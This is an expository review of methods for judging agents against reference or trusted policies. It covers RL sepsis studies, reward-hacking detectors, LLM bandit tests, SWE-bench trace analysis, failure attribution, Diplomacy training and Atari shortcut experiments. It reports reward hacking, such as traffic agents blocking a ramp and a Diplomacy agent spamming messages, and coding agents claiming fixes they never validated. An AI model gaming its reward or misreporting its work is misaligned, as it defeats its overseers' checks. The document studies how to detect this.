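Another control tests whether agreement predicts death in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered hours. It showed no association, but this is weak evidence against confounding. Severity of illness doesn't affect whether a patient dies in an odd or even hour, so the result would probably be the same even with heavy confounding.

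Unrecorded differences remain the main problem. OVISS has no data on the source of the infection or on how quickly clinicians controlled it. Kalimouttou and colleagues report an E-value of 1.46, so an unrecorded factor could explain the whole association if it changed both the chance of agreement and the risk of death by a factor of 1.46. The same calculation for the confidence limit nearest to no effect gives about 1.27, so a weaker factor could make the result statistically insignificant.

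The result also depends on choices in the analysis. It was no longer statistically significant with two-hour steps, or with equal weights for the parts of the reward. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 changed the odds ratio to 0.91, with a confidence interval that included 1. Murray and colleagues also question the reward, which gave −20 for a death and +1 for each reduction in norepinephrine. Without discounting, twenty reductions would cancel out a death.

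Kalimouttou and colleagues also used importance sampling, but their main text doesn't give the effective sample size, which may be small. Among patients for whom both the rule and the clinician started vasopressin, the starting hour matched for only 14%. At least 56% of the test patients never received vasopressin although the rule would have started it, and these patients would have no weight if the estimate required exact matches.

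OVISS therefore only partly addresses the criticism about confounding and barely addresses the one about sample size. Murray and colleagues report that randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs found a relative risk of death of 0.95 (confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04). Better timing might produce a larger benefit than those trials found, but a trial of the rule itself would be needed to show this.

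### Distance from a trusted policy

Where the reference is an earlier trusted policy, a large departure from it could be a sign of reward hacking.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this idea with simulated traffic and a simulated epidemic. In one traffic task, the designers want short commutes but reward a high average speed. Small networks learn to merge onto the highway, but larger ones learn to stop on the ramp. The many cars on the highway then go faster, which raises the average speed, but the passengers on the ramp never arrive.

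Pan and colleagues labelled 74 trained policies as acceptable or problematic based on their true reward, leaving out ambiguous cases. A detector then had to classify them without access to that reward. It ran the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, measured the distance between that policy's action probabilities and the trusted policy's in the same state. It then took either the mean or the range (largest minus smallest) of these distances over the run.

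Each score below is the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy has a larger distance than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. The distances are Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger, two standard measures of how much probability distributions differ.

| Task and fault in the reward | Problematic / acceptable policies | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
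|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 7 / 3 | 81% | 81% | 76% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 9 / 7 | 75% | 75% | 57% |
| Merging, speed instead of commute time | 7 / 16 | 53% | 55% | 71% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 / 3 | 89% | 89% | 74% |
| Epidemic, political cost left out | 6 / 7 | 45% | 60% | 88% |

The mean distance was little better than guessing on the task with the blocked ramp. No detector worked on every task, and a user wouldn't know in advance which one to choose. The samples are also small, and the 89% for the bottleneck comes from comparisons with only three acceptable policies.

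A few large departures can be lost in a mean when most departures are small, which may be why the range did so much better in the epidemic. But neither statistic distinguishes harmful departures from improvements.

### Comparing state distributions instead

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues that the comparison should cover the states a policy reaches as well as its actions. In the paper's simulated diabetes task, the reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. One agent's doses are only slightly lower than the trusted policy's, but the patient's typical glucose level ends up far outside the healthy range. Small differences in actions can add up, as in compounding error.

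They compare occupancy measures, which are state distributions that also include the action taken and give less weight to later steps. Their preferred distance is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

χ² = Σ μ_agent² / μ_trusted − 1,

where μ is the share of time each policy spends in each state and action, and the sum is over all of them. To see how it behaves, we can sort a patient's glucose levels into just two states. Suppose that the trusted policy keeps the level healthy 99% of the time and the agent only 50%. Then χ² = 0.25/0.99 + 0.25/0.01 − 1 = 24.3. If the trusted policy had kept it healthy 99.9% of the time, χ² would be about 249. The distance grows very quickly when an agent spends time in states that the trusted policy rarely visits.

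This distance comes with a guarantee. Suppose the reward used in training has a correlation of r with the true reward on the states and actions of the trusted policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the agent must be better than the trusted policy on the true reward if

gain in training reward > √((1 − r²) χ²),

with the gain measured in standard deviations of the training reward under the trusted policy. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a gain of more than 0.6 is enough. With the χ² of 24.3 from the example, the agent needs almost 3. They also prove that almost no distance between action probabilities can give such a guarantee, because a small change in one action can lead to states that are arbitrarily bad.

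They tested the idea by penalising agents during training for their distance from the trusted policy. These are the median true rewards over five random seeds, with χ² as the measure for both kinds of distance.

| Task | Trusted policy | No penalty | Action penalty | State-and-action penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
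| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 |

The glucose result strongly supports the argument, while the traffic result is close. A penalty on states alone scored −2.18 in traffic, worse than the action penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a designer normally couldn't see. The experiment tests training with a penalty, so it doesn't show how well the distance would detect a bad policy after training.

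The guarantee also has a gap, because the correlation is measured only in states the trusted policy visits and doesn't constrain the true reward anywhere else. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) works out the worst true reward that fits a given correlation, and shows that it can be arbitrarily bad in states the trusted policy never visits. In the states it does visit, the paper's bound is more exact than Laidlaw and colleagues', but both bounds become positive at the same gain, so the same policies are certain to be improvements under either one.

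An agent that finds a better way to do something will often have to visit new states. Neither bound can distinguish this agent from one that has found a new way to cheat, so a person has to look at what happens in those states.

### Control plots and checks

The most useful control for a plot of outcomes against disagreement with experts is to replace the outcome with something the agent's advice could not have affected. In a sepsis study, this could be each patient's predicted risk of death on admission. If patients whose later treatment matched the policy were already at lower risk when they arrived, the plot will be U-shaped even though the risks were predicted before any treatment.

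A second control is to shuffle the recommendations among patients of similar severity. The shuffled policy recommends each dose as often as the original but no longer fits the dose to the individual. If its curve looks like the original policy's, the plot is not evidence that the original policy chooses well for each patient.

The following checks are also worth requiring.

| Check | Reason for doubt |
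|---|---|
| Plot random, no-treatment and simple guideline policies on the same axes | Their curves look like the learned policy's |
| Show the number of patients and their average severity at each point | The lowest point contains the mildest cases |
| Use differences at each step, in actual doses | The result disappears when excess and deficit can't cancel |
| Retrain from new random starts and with other state definitions | The policies disagree with one another as much as with the experts |
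| Report effective sample size, and the severity and length of stay of patients with weight | The estimate rests on a few short, easy cases |
| Change the time step, discount and reward weights | The benefit depends on one setting |

The distance from a trusted policy also needs a baseline. Retraining the trusted policy from several random starts shows how far apart acceptable policies can be. The agent's mean and largest action distances can then be plotted beside that range, along with histograms of the states each policy reaches. A distance can't show whether states that none of the trusted policies visit are good or bad, so the share of time the agent spends in them should be reported separately, with recordings of what it does there.

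## Applying the comparison to language-model agents

A language-model agent's state is a text history of its instructions, its earlier messages and the results of its tool calls. Its action is the next message, which may include a tool call such as a web search or a file edit. After a few steps, two runs on the same task rarely have identical histories, even if the same agent produced both. A recorded reference run therefore seldom shows what the reference would have done in the agent's exact situation.

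Many different actions can also be correct. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, call correctness in such systems "distributional rather than point-valued", because the same request can have many acceptable answers. They add that a wrong decision at step 7 may not become visible until step 50, after many other decisions have built on it. Small tasks with a known ideal policy largely avoid these problems.

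### Bandits and tic-tac-toe

A bandit problem gives an agent several buttons, each with its own unknown average reward, and a limited number of presses. The agent has to divide its presses between trying new buttons and pressing the best one so far. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) described such problems in text to three versions of Google's Gemma 2 model, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Each run lasted 50 presses. At every step, the model received a list of its earlier presses and rewards, reasoned in writing and named a button. If the model didn't name a valid button, the program pressed one at random.

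The reference policy was UCB (upper confidence bound), an algorithm that adds a bonus to each button's average reward and presses the button with the highest total. The bonus shrinks with each press of that button and is infinite for an untried one, so UCB starts by pressing every button once. Schmied and colleagues treat UCB as optimal, but with 20 buttons the two larger models had lower regret than UCB after 50 presses, which the researchers attribute to the short runs. UCB uses 20 of those presses to try each button once, which is probably too many, so departing from UCB in such a short run isn't always a mistake.

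They measured greediness by coverage, the share of buttons the model pressed at least once. With ten buttons, the smallest model covered 40% and the larger ones 65%, and coverage hardly rose after the first ten presses. Pressing at random would cover 65% in ten presses and over 99% in 50. But random pressing earns little, so coverage is only useful alongside regret. When the buttons had numbers instead of colours, the largest model's coverage rose to almost 90%. The ideal policy doesn't depend on the buttons' names, so at least part of the model's shortfall came from the wording.

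The test for frequency bias, the tendency to copy whatever action is most common in the history, used artificial histories that repeated one action up to 100 times. A choice counted as biased only if the history contained a better action. The smallest model copied the most frequent action 96% of the time, and the largest did so 14% of the time.

The knowing-doing gap is the difference between stating the right action and taking it. Schmied and colleagues told the largest model to write out UCB, calculate each button's value and act on the result. Its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. Yet even with a correct calculation, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives 64%.)

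These percentages exaggerate the number of separate mistakes. UCB always selects an untried button if there is one, so pressing the best of the tried buttons counts as an error until every button has been tried. If a model tries nine buttons first and never tries the tenth, it has made one omission, but each of the remaining 41 presses can count as an error.

Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models with reinforcement learning, which lowered their regret. These are other results for the smallest.

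| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of ten buttons | 40% | About 52% |
| Copying the most frequent action, after 0–10 repeats | 70% | 35% |
| Average tic-tac-toe return against random play | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Average tic-tac-toe return against a tree-search program | −0.95 | 0 |

As copying fell, the share of choices that went to neither the most frequent button nor the best one so far rose from 8% to 35%. Some of these choices may be useful exploration and others mistakes. Schmied and colleagues conclude that training also narrows the knowing-doing gap, but they measured the gap only in the largest model, and their training results are for the two smaller ones.

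An experiment with forced exploration gives better evidence about the cause of the high regret. The largest model nearly matched UCB when the program made it press every button once at the start. It could choose well with enough information, but it didn't gather that information by itself. An extra reward of 1 for each new button during training raised coverage from 50% to 70%. The buttons' average rewards were between 0 and 1, so an ideal policy for this training reward would have tried all ten, and the trained model still fell short of it.

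In tic-tac-toe, a win gives 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so a return of 0.15 means wins exceeded losses by 15 percentage points. Perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, so no agent can average more than 0 against an opponent that makes no mistakes. Training brought the model to that level against the tree-search program. Against random play, a perfect player would win almost every game, so the model's return of 0.75 leaves room for improvement. Without a list of legal moves in the prompt, the return was only 0.45.

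Gemma 2 dates from 2024, so these percentages are weak evidence about the much stronger agents of 2026, but the tests work for any model. Some richer tasks can also provide exact references, including the small web tasks that Mu and colleagues solved exactly and the solver-graded problems that Shen and colleagues used.

### Successful runs and milestones as references

No program can compute the best next step in fixing a software bug, but a successful run on the same bug can serve as a reference. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,500 runs from five combinations of model and harness on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests that check each solution. Its tool, TraceProbe, describes each step by its type and target, such as "read file A", then finds the longest series of steps that two runs share in the same order.

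Suppose the reference reads A, edits A and runs the tests, while the agent reads B, reads A and edits A. Both include the steps "read A, edit A" in that order, so reading B is an extra step and running the tests is a missing one. The alignment is the same whether reading B was a mistake or a sensible precaution.

Failed runs often diverged from a successful reference, but so did runs in general. The next table compares pairs of harnesses that used the same model.

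| Runs compared with a reference | Different choice of files | Unstable edits | Different completion behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, failed runs | 95.0% | 37.6% | 57.4% |
| GPT-5.4, comparisons not limited to failures | 93.0% | 31.4% | 47.0% |
| Opus 4.6, failed runs | 38.5% | 15.4% | 38.5% |
| Opus 4.6, comparisons not limited to failures | 18.6% | 13.2% | 13.6% |

With GPT-5.4, working in different files is almost no evidence that a run failed. With Opus 4.6 it is stronger evidence, because failed runs did this about twice as often as successful ones, although there were only 52 failed runs.

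Shu and colleagues also tried replacing the GPT-5.4 reference with the shortest successful run on each task. The rating for choice of files changed in only 0.7% of comparisons, compared with 22% for unstable edits. Although stable, the file-choice rating was of little use for separating good runs from bad ones, because nearly every GPT-5.4 run diverged in its choice of files.

Milestones allow more variety than a whole reference run, because an agent can reach them by different routes. Shu and colleagues took theirs from the published fix for each bug. In the five setups, agents edited every file that the fix changes in 82–86% of tasks but solved only 64–78%, so reaching this milestone doesn't guarantee success. Another milestone was a passing validation command, such as a test run. Agents reached it in only 1.4–4.4% of tasks, so requiring it would mark most successful runs as failures.

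TraceProbe also looks for warning signs that need no reference. The most consistent was the search loop, in which an agent searches or reads at least ten times in a row without editing or testing anything. It occurred in 56% of failed runs and 41% of successful ones. Since most runs succeeded, only about 34% of runs with a search loop failed, compared with 27% of all runs. Search loops were also more common on harder tasks, which may partly explain the difference.

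*InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) takes milestones from the runs themselves to explain why the same agent can succeed once and fail the next time. It is designed for groups of agents in which one, the orchestrator, assigns work to the others. The system splits the orchestrator's messages where their meaning changes sharply, and a language model suggests a milestone for each part, such as finding an exchange rate. A developer edits the list, and a flow diagram then shows how many runs reached each milestone directly, after a failed attempt, or not at all.

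In one case study, Microsoft's Magentic-One system tried five times to rebalance an investment portfolio and never finished. The diagram and logs showed that some runs kept searching websites until a CAPTCHA blocked them, while others got further by writing a script to fetch the prices. Runs can therefore be useful references for one another even if none succeeds.

The evidence that the tool helps is thin. A developer who had contributed to its design carried out the case study, and five others tried it and gave interviews, but nobody measured whether the tool helped them diagnose failures more accurately. It also relies on a language model to judge whether a run reached a milestone, and its designers expect difficulties when runs take very different routes.

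### Finding the step that caused a failure

Another option is to give the run to a second language model and ask which step went wrong. This doesn't require a successful run or a list of milestones, but such judges are often wrong. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, tested these judges on two sets of failed runs. They made one set, AgentErrata, by inserting faults into successful runs, so they knew the faulty step. In the other, Who&When, people had marked it.

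AgentScope first turns the agent's run into a graph. Each step becomes a node with a summary of its purpose, reasoning and action, and links show which steps depend on which. For each of ten types of failure, the program then checks the relevant steps, mostly by asking a language model a narrow question, such as whether a tool call matches the purpose stated just before it. Finally, it picks one decisive error from the candidates.

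These are the results with GPT-5.1 as the judging model and no access to the correct solution.

| Method | Exact step, 303 runs with inserted faults | Within three steps, same runs | Exact step, 58 runs marked by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the whole run at once | 3.3% | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Judge reads step by step | 1.3% | 13.2% | 24.1% |
| AgentScope | 31.4% | 54.1% | 22.4% |

AgentScope has a large lead on the inserted faults partly because Bi and colleagues inserted the same ten types of failure that it checks for. On the runs that people marked, the step-by-step judge found 14 of the 58 steps and AgentScope found 13. No method in the table found the exact step in even a third of the runs.

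The two sets also define the right answer differently. Who&When generally marks the first mistake, while AgentScope marks the one that best explains the outcome. In the Connect Four game with eight mistakes, the first mistake was the opening move, but the error on move 22 decided the result. Exact values would show how much each mistake worsened the agent's position. Without them, a reported accuracy is hard to interpret unless it comes with a definition of the failing step.

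*Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to catch errors before the agent acts. The method combines past runs into one graph, with a node for each distinct action and links showing the order of actions. A neural network uses this graph to label each proposed action, for example as repeated, illegal or missing a precondition (an agent can't clean a plate before picking it up). If the label indicates an error, the agent receives a warning and chooses again.

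Tests with GPT-4o-mini as the agent compared the graph method with a simple word-frequency classifier and with GPT-4o as a judge given no examples.

| Task | Graph method | Word frequencies | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in text | 64% | 58% | 32% |
| Travel planning | 93% | 93% | 4% |

The judge's 4% accuracy is worse than uniform random guessing, so the judge probably applied the labels differently from the language models that originally assigned them. Because the labels came from those models and were then filtered by a script, these accuracies measure agreement with the labels, not with an ideal policy.

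The warnings raised the share of completed tasks by an average of 14.69% across four benchmarks and three small models. But agents also improved with warnings from inaccurate judges, so some of the gain may come from making the agent reconsider, whether or not the diagnosis was right. Giving the same number of warnings at random steps would help separate the two effects.

### Stated reasoning as evidence

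An agent's written reasoning may not explain its action. The largest Gemma 2 model often calculated the right button and pressed another, a mismatch called the knowing-doing gap. Without written reasoning, all three models covered only 25% of ten buttons, so writing it did change their choices, but this does not show that the stated reason produced any particular choice.

An agent's actions can match its stated reasoning even when that reasoning misstates its goal. Suppose a coding agent writes that it will read the tests to understand a bug, and then opens them. It would also open them if it were looking for a way to pass the tests without fixing the bug. AgentScope's check for mismatches would flag neither case.

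An agent's statements about its results also need checking. Shu and colleagues counted runs that ended with a claim such as "fixed" or "resolved" but had no successful validation command after the last edit. These unvalidated claims hardly distinguished successful runs from failed ones, appearing in 7.6% and 9.5% of them respectively. A time strip can show the agent's stated reasoning in its own row, but the comparison with the reference should use the agent's actions.

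### Patterns in Diplomacy without an ideal policy

Comparing an agent with its own earlier versions can reveal patterns without an ideal policy. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and compete for territory. The study covers 6,400 trajectories from two training runs of the language model Qwen3, only one of which improved.

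To look for patterns, the researchers had language models summarise the games and suggest what had changed during training. Separately, they fed the agent's text to another model and applied a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal activity into many features, which often correspond to recognisable concepts. They searched for features that became more or less active as training went on, and a language model grouped the related ones. One group showed that the agent increasingly wrote in the style of Napoleon.

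A classifier using 20 features could also tell the two training runs apart by the sixth batch of games, whereas their rewards separated at about the ninth. Most of the difference came from one feature, which corresponded to correctly using the tool that ends a phase of the game. Only the successful run learned to do this. However, any lasting difference between two runs will let a classifier separate them, so it would take further runs to show that this feature predicts failure.

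The method also revealed reward hacking. The agent received 1 for each supply centre it gained (a territory that counts towards winning) and 0.02 for each message it sent in certain phases, so 50 messages were worth as much as a centre. It learned to send duplicate messages, which an optimal policy for this reward might also do. It also began writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing, so the habit seems to have spread to a similar action.

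Three experts judged whether the suggested patterns were helpful. Yan, Yu and colleagues then tested whether knowing a pattern helped language models tell which of two short excerpts came later in training.

| Source of the patterns | Average helpfulness rating, from 0 to 1 | Patterns that significantly helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model summaries | 0.90 | 3 of 14 |
| Groups of features | 0.85 | 26 of 29 |
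| Single features | 0.63 | 9 of 20 |

The source the experts liked best did worst, although short excerpts put patterns in long-term strategy at a disadvantage. Choosing one excerpt from each pair because it showed the pattern also made the task easier. In a similar test with 32 people, the effect of knowing a pattern ranged from a 52-point gain in accuracy to a 28-point loss.

Finally, they added ten of the patterns to the instructions of an untrained Qwen3 agent. Its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65, with ten games in each condition. They report p = 0.006, but the published averages and standard deviations give a p-value of about 0.06. The result is encouraging, but more games are needed to confirm it, and the experiment can't show which of the ten patterns helped.

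## Testing what a plot seems to show

Two policies can take the same actions for different reasons. In the Atari game Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball, and the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a small delay. An agent can therefore play well by watching the ball or by watching the opponent's paddle. Plots of the two strategies would look nearly the same, and both strategies could agree with an ideal policy on almost every step. The plots would clearly differ only if the opponent stopped following the ball.

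A plot can suggest why an agent acts as it does, but supporting the explanation takes further tests. Researchers can first express the pattern as a number, so that later results can contradict it. They can then change the environment so that rival explanations predict different actions, as swapping the exits did for rival explanations of the agent's goal. If they have access to the network, they can then look in it for the information the agent would need if the explanation were right, and check whether editing that information changes what the agent does.

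### Writing the pattern as a number

A behaviour measure can supply this number. Rachum and colleagues' examples all average some function of the policy's actions over a fixed set of observations, so calculating them doesn't require running the agent. A robot's jerkiness, for instance, is the average squared change in its action from one observation to the next.

The paper's most detailed example uses a highway simulator in which a car can move left, move right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. It takes six observations from training, each two steps before a crash. The agent had moved left in two of them, moved right in two and sped up in two. The measure is the average probability that a policy repeats the action that preceded the crash. The calculation below uses invented probabilities for two versions of an agent.

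| Observation | Action before the crash | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | Left | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 3 | Right | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | Right | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 5 | Speed up | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 6 | Speed up | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| **Measure** | | **0.20** | **0.50** |

The increase comes entirely from moving left and speeding up. A policy that chose randomly among the five actions would also score 0.20, so the earlier version's score is no evidence that it had learned to avoid these crashes. Calculating the reference policy's score on the same six observations would show how far each version is from the ideal.

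The choice of observations can make a measurement misleading. Rachum and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked theirs, and observations chosen because the agent crashed soon afterwards will tend to exaggerate how often it acts dangerously. Someone who notices a pattern in one set of runs should therefore measure it on observations from another set. The observations can also be too narrow. If one agent overtakes from 20 metres behind another car and a second agent does so from 10 metres, a measure that uses only the 20-metre observation will miss the second agent's overtaking. A policy's action may also be arbitrary at an observation it never reaches.

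A measure's name can also be misleading. Rachum and colleagues suggest measuring tailgating by the probability that a car close behind another does anything except slow down. An agent that always changes lanes in that situation would get the highest possible score, although it isn't tailgating.

Even a good measure doesn't establish why the agent behaves as it does. In Rachum and colleagues' training run, the agent first learned to avoid collisions, then began to drive faster and crash more. They attribute this to the reward, which gives up to 0.4 per step for speed and subtracts 1 for a crash, so a fast driver can earn more overall despite some crashes. That may explain fast driving in general, but it doesn't explain the six chosen moments. Speeding up by one level adds only 0.2 per step, while a crash two steps later subtracts 1 and ends the run. If another action would have avoided the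 crash, the agent made a mistake, and its per-step regret would measure the size of that mistake.

### What saliency maps can suggest

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) used such maps to study a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time. As the ball approached, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and little else, not even the ball. The paper took this as evidence that the agent had overfitted to an opponent whose movements were completely predictable.

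Saliency maps of other strong Pong agents look more reassuring. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, the objects a good player would watch. But a saliency map shows where the important parts of the image are, not how the agent uses them. An agent might look at the opponent's paddle to aim past it, or to work out where the ball is.

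In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2020), Atrey, Clary and Jensen found that researchers often used saliency maps to support explanations that were subjective or unfalsifiable. They proposed turning each explanation into a prediction about what would happen if the game changed. In Breakout, for example, maps that highlight a tunnel through the bricks might suggest that the agent has learned to aim for tunnels. But when Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel, the highlighting did not reliably follow it. They concluded that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses but do not confirm them.

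### Pong with a different opponent

A change of opponent gave the first sign that Pong agents might rely on the opponent's paddle. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) describes agents trained against a paddle that constantly tracked the ball. After about 6,000 training iterations, they often won with the full 21 points. Against a human, or a paddle that tracked the ball only part of the time, the agents did no better than random play. The paper suggested that they had used the opponent's paddle as an extra indicator of the ball's position.

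Delfosse and colleagues reached the same explanation with a different method. They built agents that convert the screen into a list of objects, calculate relations such as the distance between two objects, and choose an action with a decision tree that people can read. In Pong, the tree chose actions using the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers recorded 100,000 frames of random play and found a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball. The ball also flickers on screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable guide.

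Delfosse and colleagues then hid the opponent in Pong while letting it continue to play. Both the decision-tree agents and ordinary neural-network agents fell to the level of random play. However, a decision-tree agent trained without any information about the opponent played well in both versions of the game, so hiding the opponent doesn't make Pong too hard. The ball and the agent's own paddle provide enough information.

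Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested more agents with a "lazy" opponent. The source code of Atari games is not public, so they altered the game's memory while the game was running. Whenever the ball was moving towards the agent, they replaced the opponent's vertical position with its previous value, which kept the paddle still. The table gives typical scores for agents trained with six algorithms. A Pong score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, and the first to 21 wins. The last two columns come from Boxing, where the only change was the colour of the agent's boxer.

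| Algorithm | Pong | Pong, lazy opponent | Boxing | Boxing, player coloured red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | 92 | −2 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | 77 | −7 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | 99 | −1 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | 94 | −3 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | 96 | −2 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 | 95 | −2 |

Five of the six agents went from winning at Pong to losing heavily. IMPALA's confidence intervals overlap (7 to 11 before the change and 1 to 10 after), so its play may not have got worse. It is unclear why IMPALA did better than the others. The main text describes it as the only agent with a more complex network, but the appendix lists the same type of network for PPO, which was one of the five that lost heavily.

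The Boxing columns show why a fall in score isn't enough to identify its cause. A new colour alone ruined every agent's score, including IMPALA's, so a Pong agent might also fail because the screen looks unfamiliar. The predictions of three explanations follow.

| Change in Pong | Agent watches the ball | Agent watches the opponent's paddle | Any unfamiliar image confuses the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
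| Hide the opponent | Plays well | Fails | Fails |
| Stop the opponent after its shot | Plays well | Fails | May fail |
| Draw the opponent's paddle too high | No change | Moves too high | Errors in no consistent direction |
| Recolour the score display | No change | No change | Fails |

The experiments cover the first two rows, and the results are strong evidence against the idea that these agents respond only to the ball. They don't fully distinguish between the other two explanations, but general confusion is less likely because the lazy opponent adds no new colours or shapes. The third row would be a better test because it predicts the direction of the error. Its behaviour measure could be the probability of moving towards the misplaced paddle minus the probability of moving towards the ball, on a fixed set of edited frames.

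### The ideal changes with the environment

Changing a game can also change the best possible score, so comparing an agent's scores before and after the change can be unfair. In Seaquest, much of the score comes from shooting enemies. When Blüml and colleagues removed the enemies, the DQN agent's score fell from 5,916 to 268, but even a perfect player would have lost the points for shooting them. They subtracted the score of random play in each version, which doesn't correct for a lower maximum. It would be better to calculate or estimate the optimal policy for the changed game and measure the agent's regret against it.

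The problem in Kangaroo is different. The player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb up and rescue her joey, but Delfosse and colleagues point out that punching monkeys earns more points. The six agents scored between 6,244 and 14,269 in the original game, but only between 0 and 81 without the monkeys and their coconuts. Reaching the joey was now safe, so the low scores suggest that the agents hadn't learned to do it. They don't suggest that the agents misread the screen, as the Pong agents may have done. Scores fell sharply on a simpler task in both games, but the remedy for Pong is to change what the agent can use as a cue, and for Kangaroo it is to change the reward. When Delfosse and colleagues rewarded progress towards the joey, their decision-tree agents completed the level.

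To check that the altered games were not harder, Blüml and colleagues also tested more than 120 people on 15 games, each with one altered version. People scored higher on the altered version in 13 of the games, which is good evidence that most of the changes would not trouble a human player. But everyone played the original first and had practised for about half an hour before the altered version, so practice may explain some of the gain. The players were also not experts, and a beginner's score can rise in a game where an expert's would fall, because a beginner has fewer points to lose.

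### Editing what the network represents

Some explanations make the same predictions in every environment that is practical to build. The network's internal activity can then provide more evidence, especially if researchers edit it and see what changes.

Researchers trained a network on CoinRun, the platform game from the goal experiments, and found internal features that appeared to detect coins, enemies and spinning saws. The agent failed about one level in 200. To test whether one feature was the agent's saw detector, they changed the weights so that later layers no longer received it, then ran the edited agent on 10,000 levels. They did the same for the feature that seemed to detect enemies moving left.

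| Version | Levels lost to saws | Lost to enemies moving left | Lost to enemies moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Saw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original, with invisible saws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the saw feature caused many more deaths from saws and no more from enemies. This is much stronger evidence than a highlighted saw on a saliency map, because a general loss of skill would have raised every column. (Enemies can turn round, which may be why removing the left-moving feature also raised deaths from enemies moving right.)

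The last row shows that the feature is only part of the explanation. Making the saws invisible raised deaths from saws by about 32 percentage points, and removing the feature raised them by about 12, or 39% as much, so the network must have other ways to detect saws. The method also depends on how the agent was trained. When the researchers trained a network on only 100 levels, they could make little sense of its features.

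Editing can also redirect an agent. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini and colleagues studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. They found eleven channels, each a grid of activity laid out like the maze, that tracked the position of the cheese. Raising the activity at a different place in the grid sometimes sent the mouse there instead. This control was only partial because the network represented the cheese's position in several places and the mouse also pursued other goals depending on the situation.

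*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) used a similar approach to look for plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them. Bush and colleagues trained simple linear decoders on the network's memory. For each square, one decoder predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would push a box off it. Together, the predictions showed a route before the agent took it. When the researchers added the activity pattern for a different route, the agent often followed that one.

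Successful decoding shows that a network contains information about the agent's likely route, but not that it uses this information to choose actions. The information could be a by-product of other calculations. Editing the network's activity helps test whether it is used. A large enough edit will change behaviour whatever the activity represents, so the control is a random edit of the same size, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment with steering corrections. If only the specific edit sends the agent along the predicted route, disruption probably doesn't explain the result.

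### An agent without a known ideal

Nobody has calculated the optimal policy for ForageWorld, a simulated survival task. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) built it for *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, to study agents with methods that biologists use on animals. The world is a grid of 96 by 96 cells, and the agent sees only the 9 by 11 cells around it. It has to find cows and water, sleep, and avoid predators. Each episode has a new layout.

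Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that the agent gets a positive reward only if its health, food, water and energy are all above half, but their formula gives a different result. Someone could therefore easily construct the wrong ideal policy.

reward = 0.1 × (1 + number of levels above half − number below half)

The reward is 0.3 when three levels are above half and one is below, and it is still 0.1 when two are above and two are below. A reference policy based on the written description would treat one low level as much more serious than the agent's training did.

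In the plots, the agent first makes widening loops around its starting point, much like an ant searching for its nest. Later it returns to places where it found food, often directly. This looks like exploration followed by the use of a remembered map. Agents without memory survived for much less time and often got stuck in small loops. This shows that memory matters, but not that the agent remembers where the food is. It might only remember which way it has been going, so that it doesn't turn back on itself.

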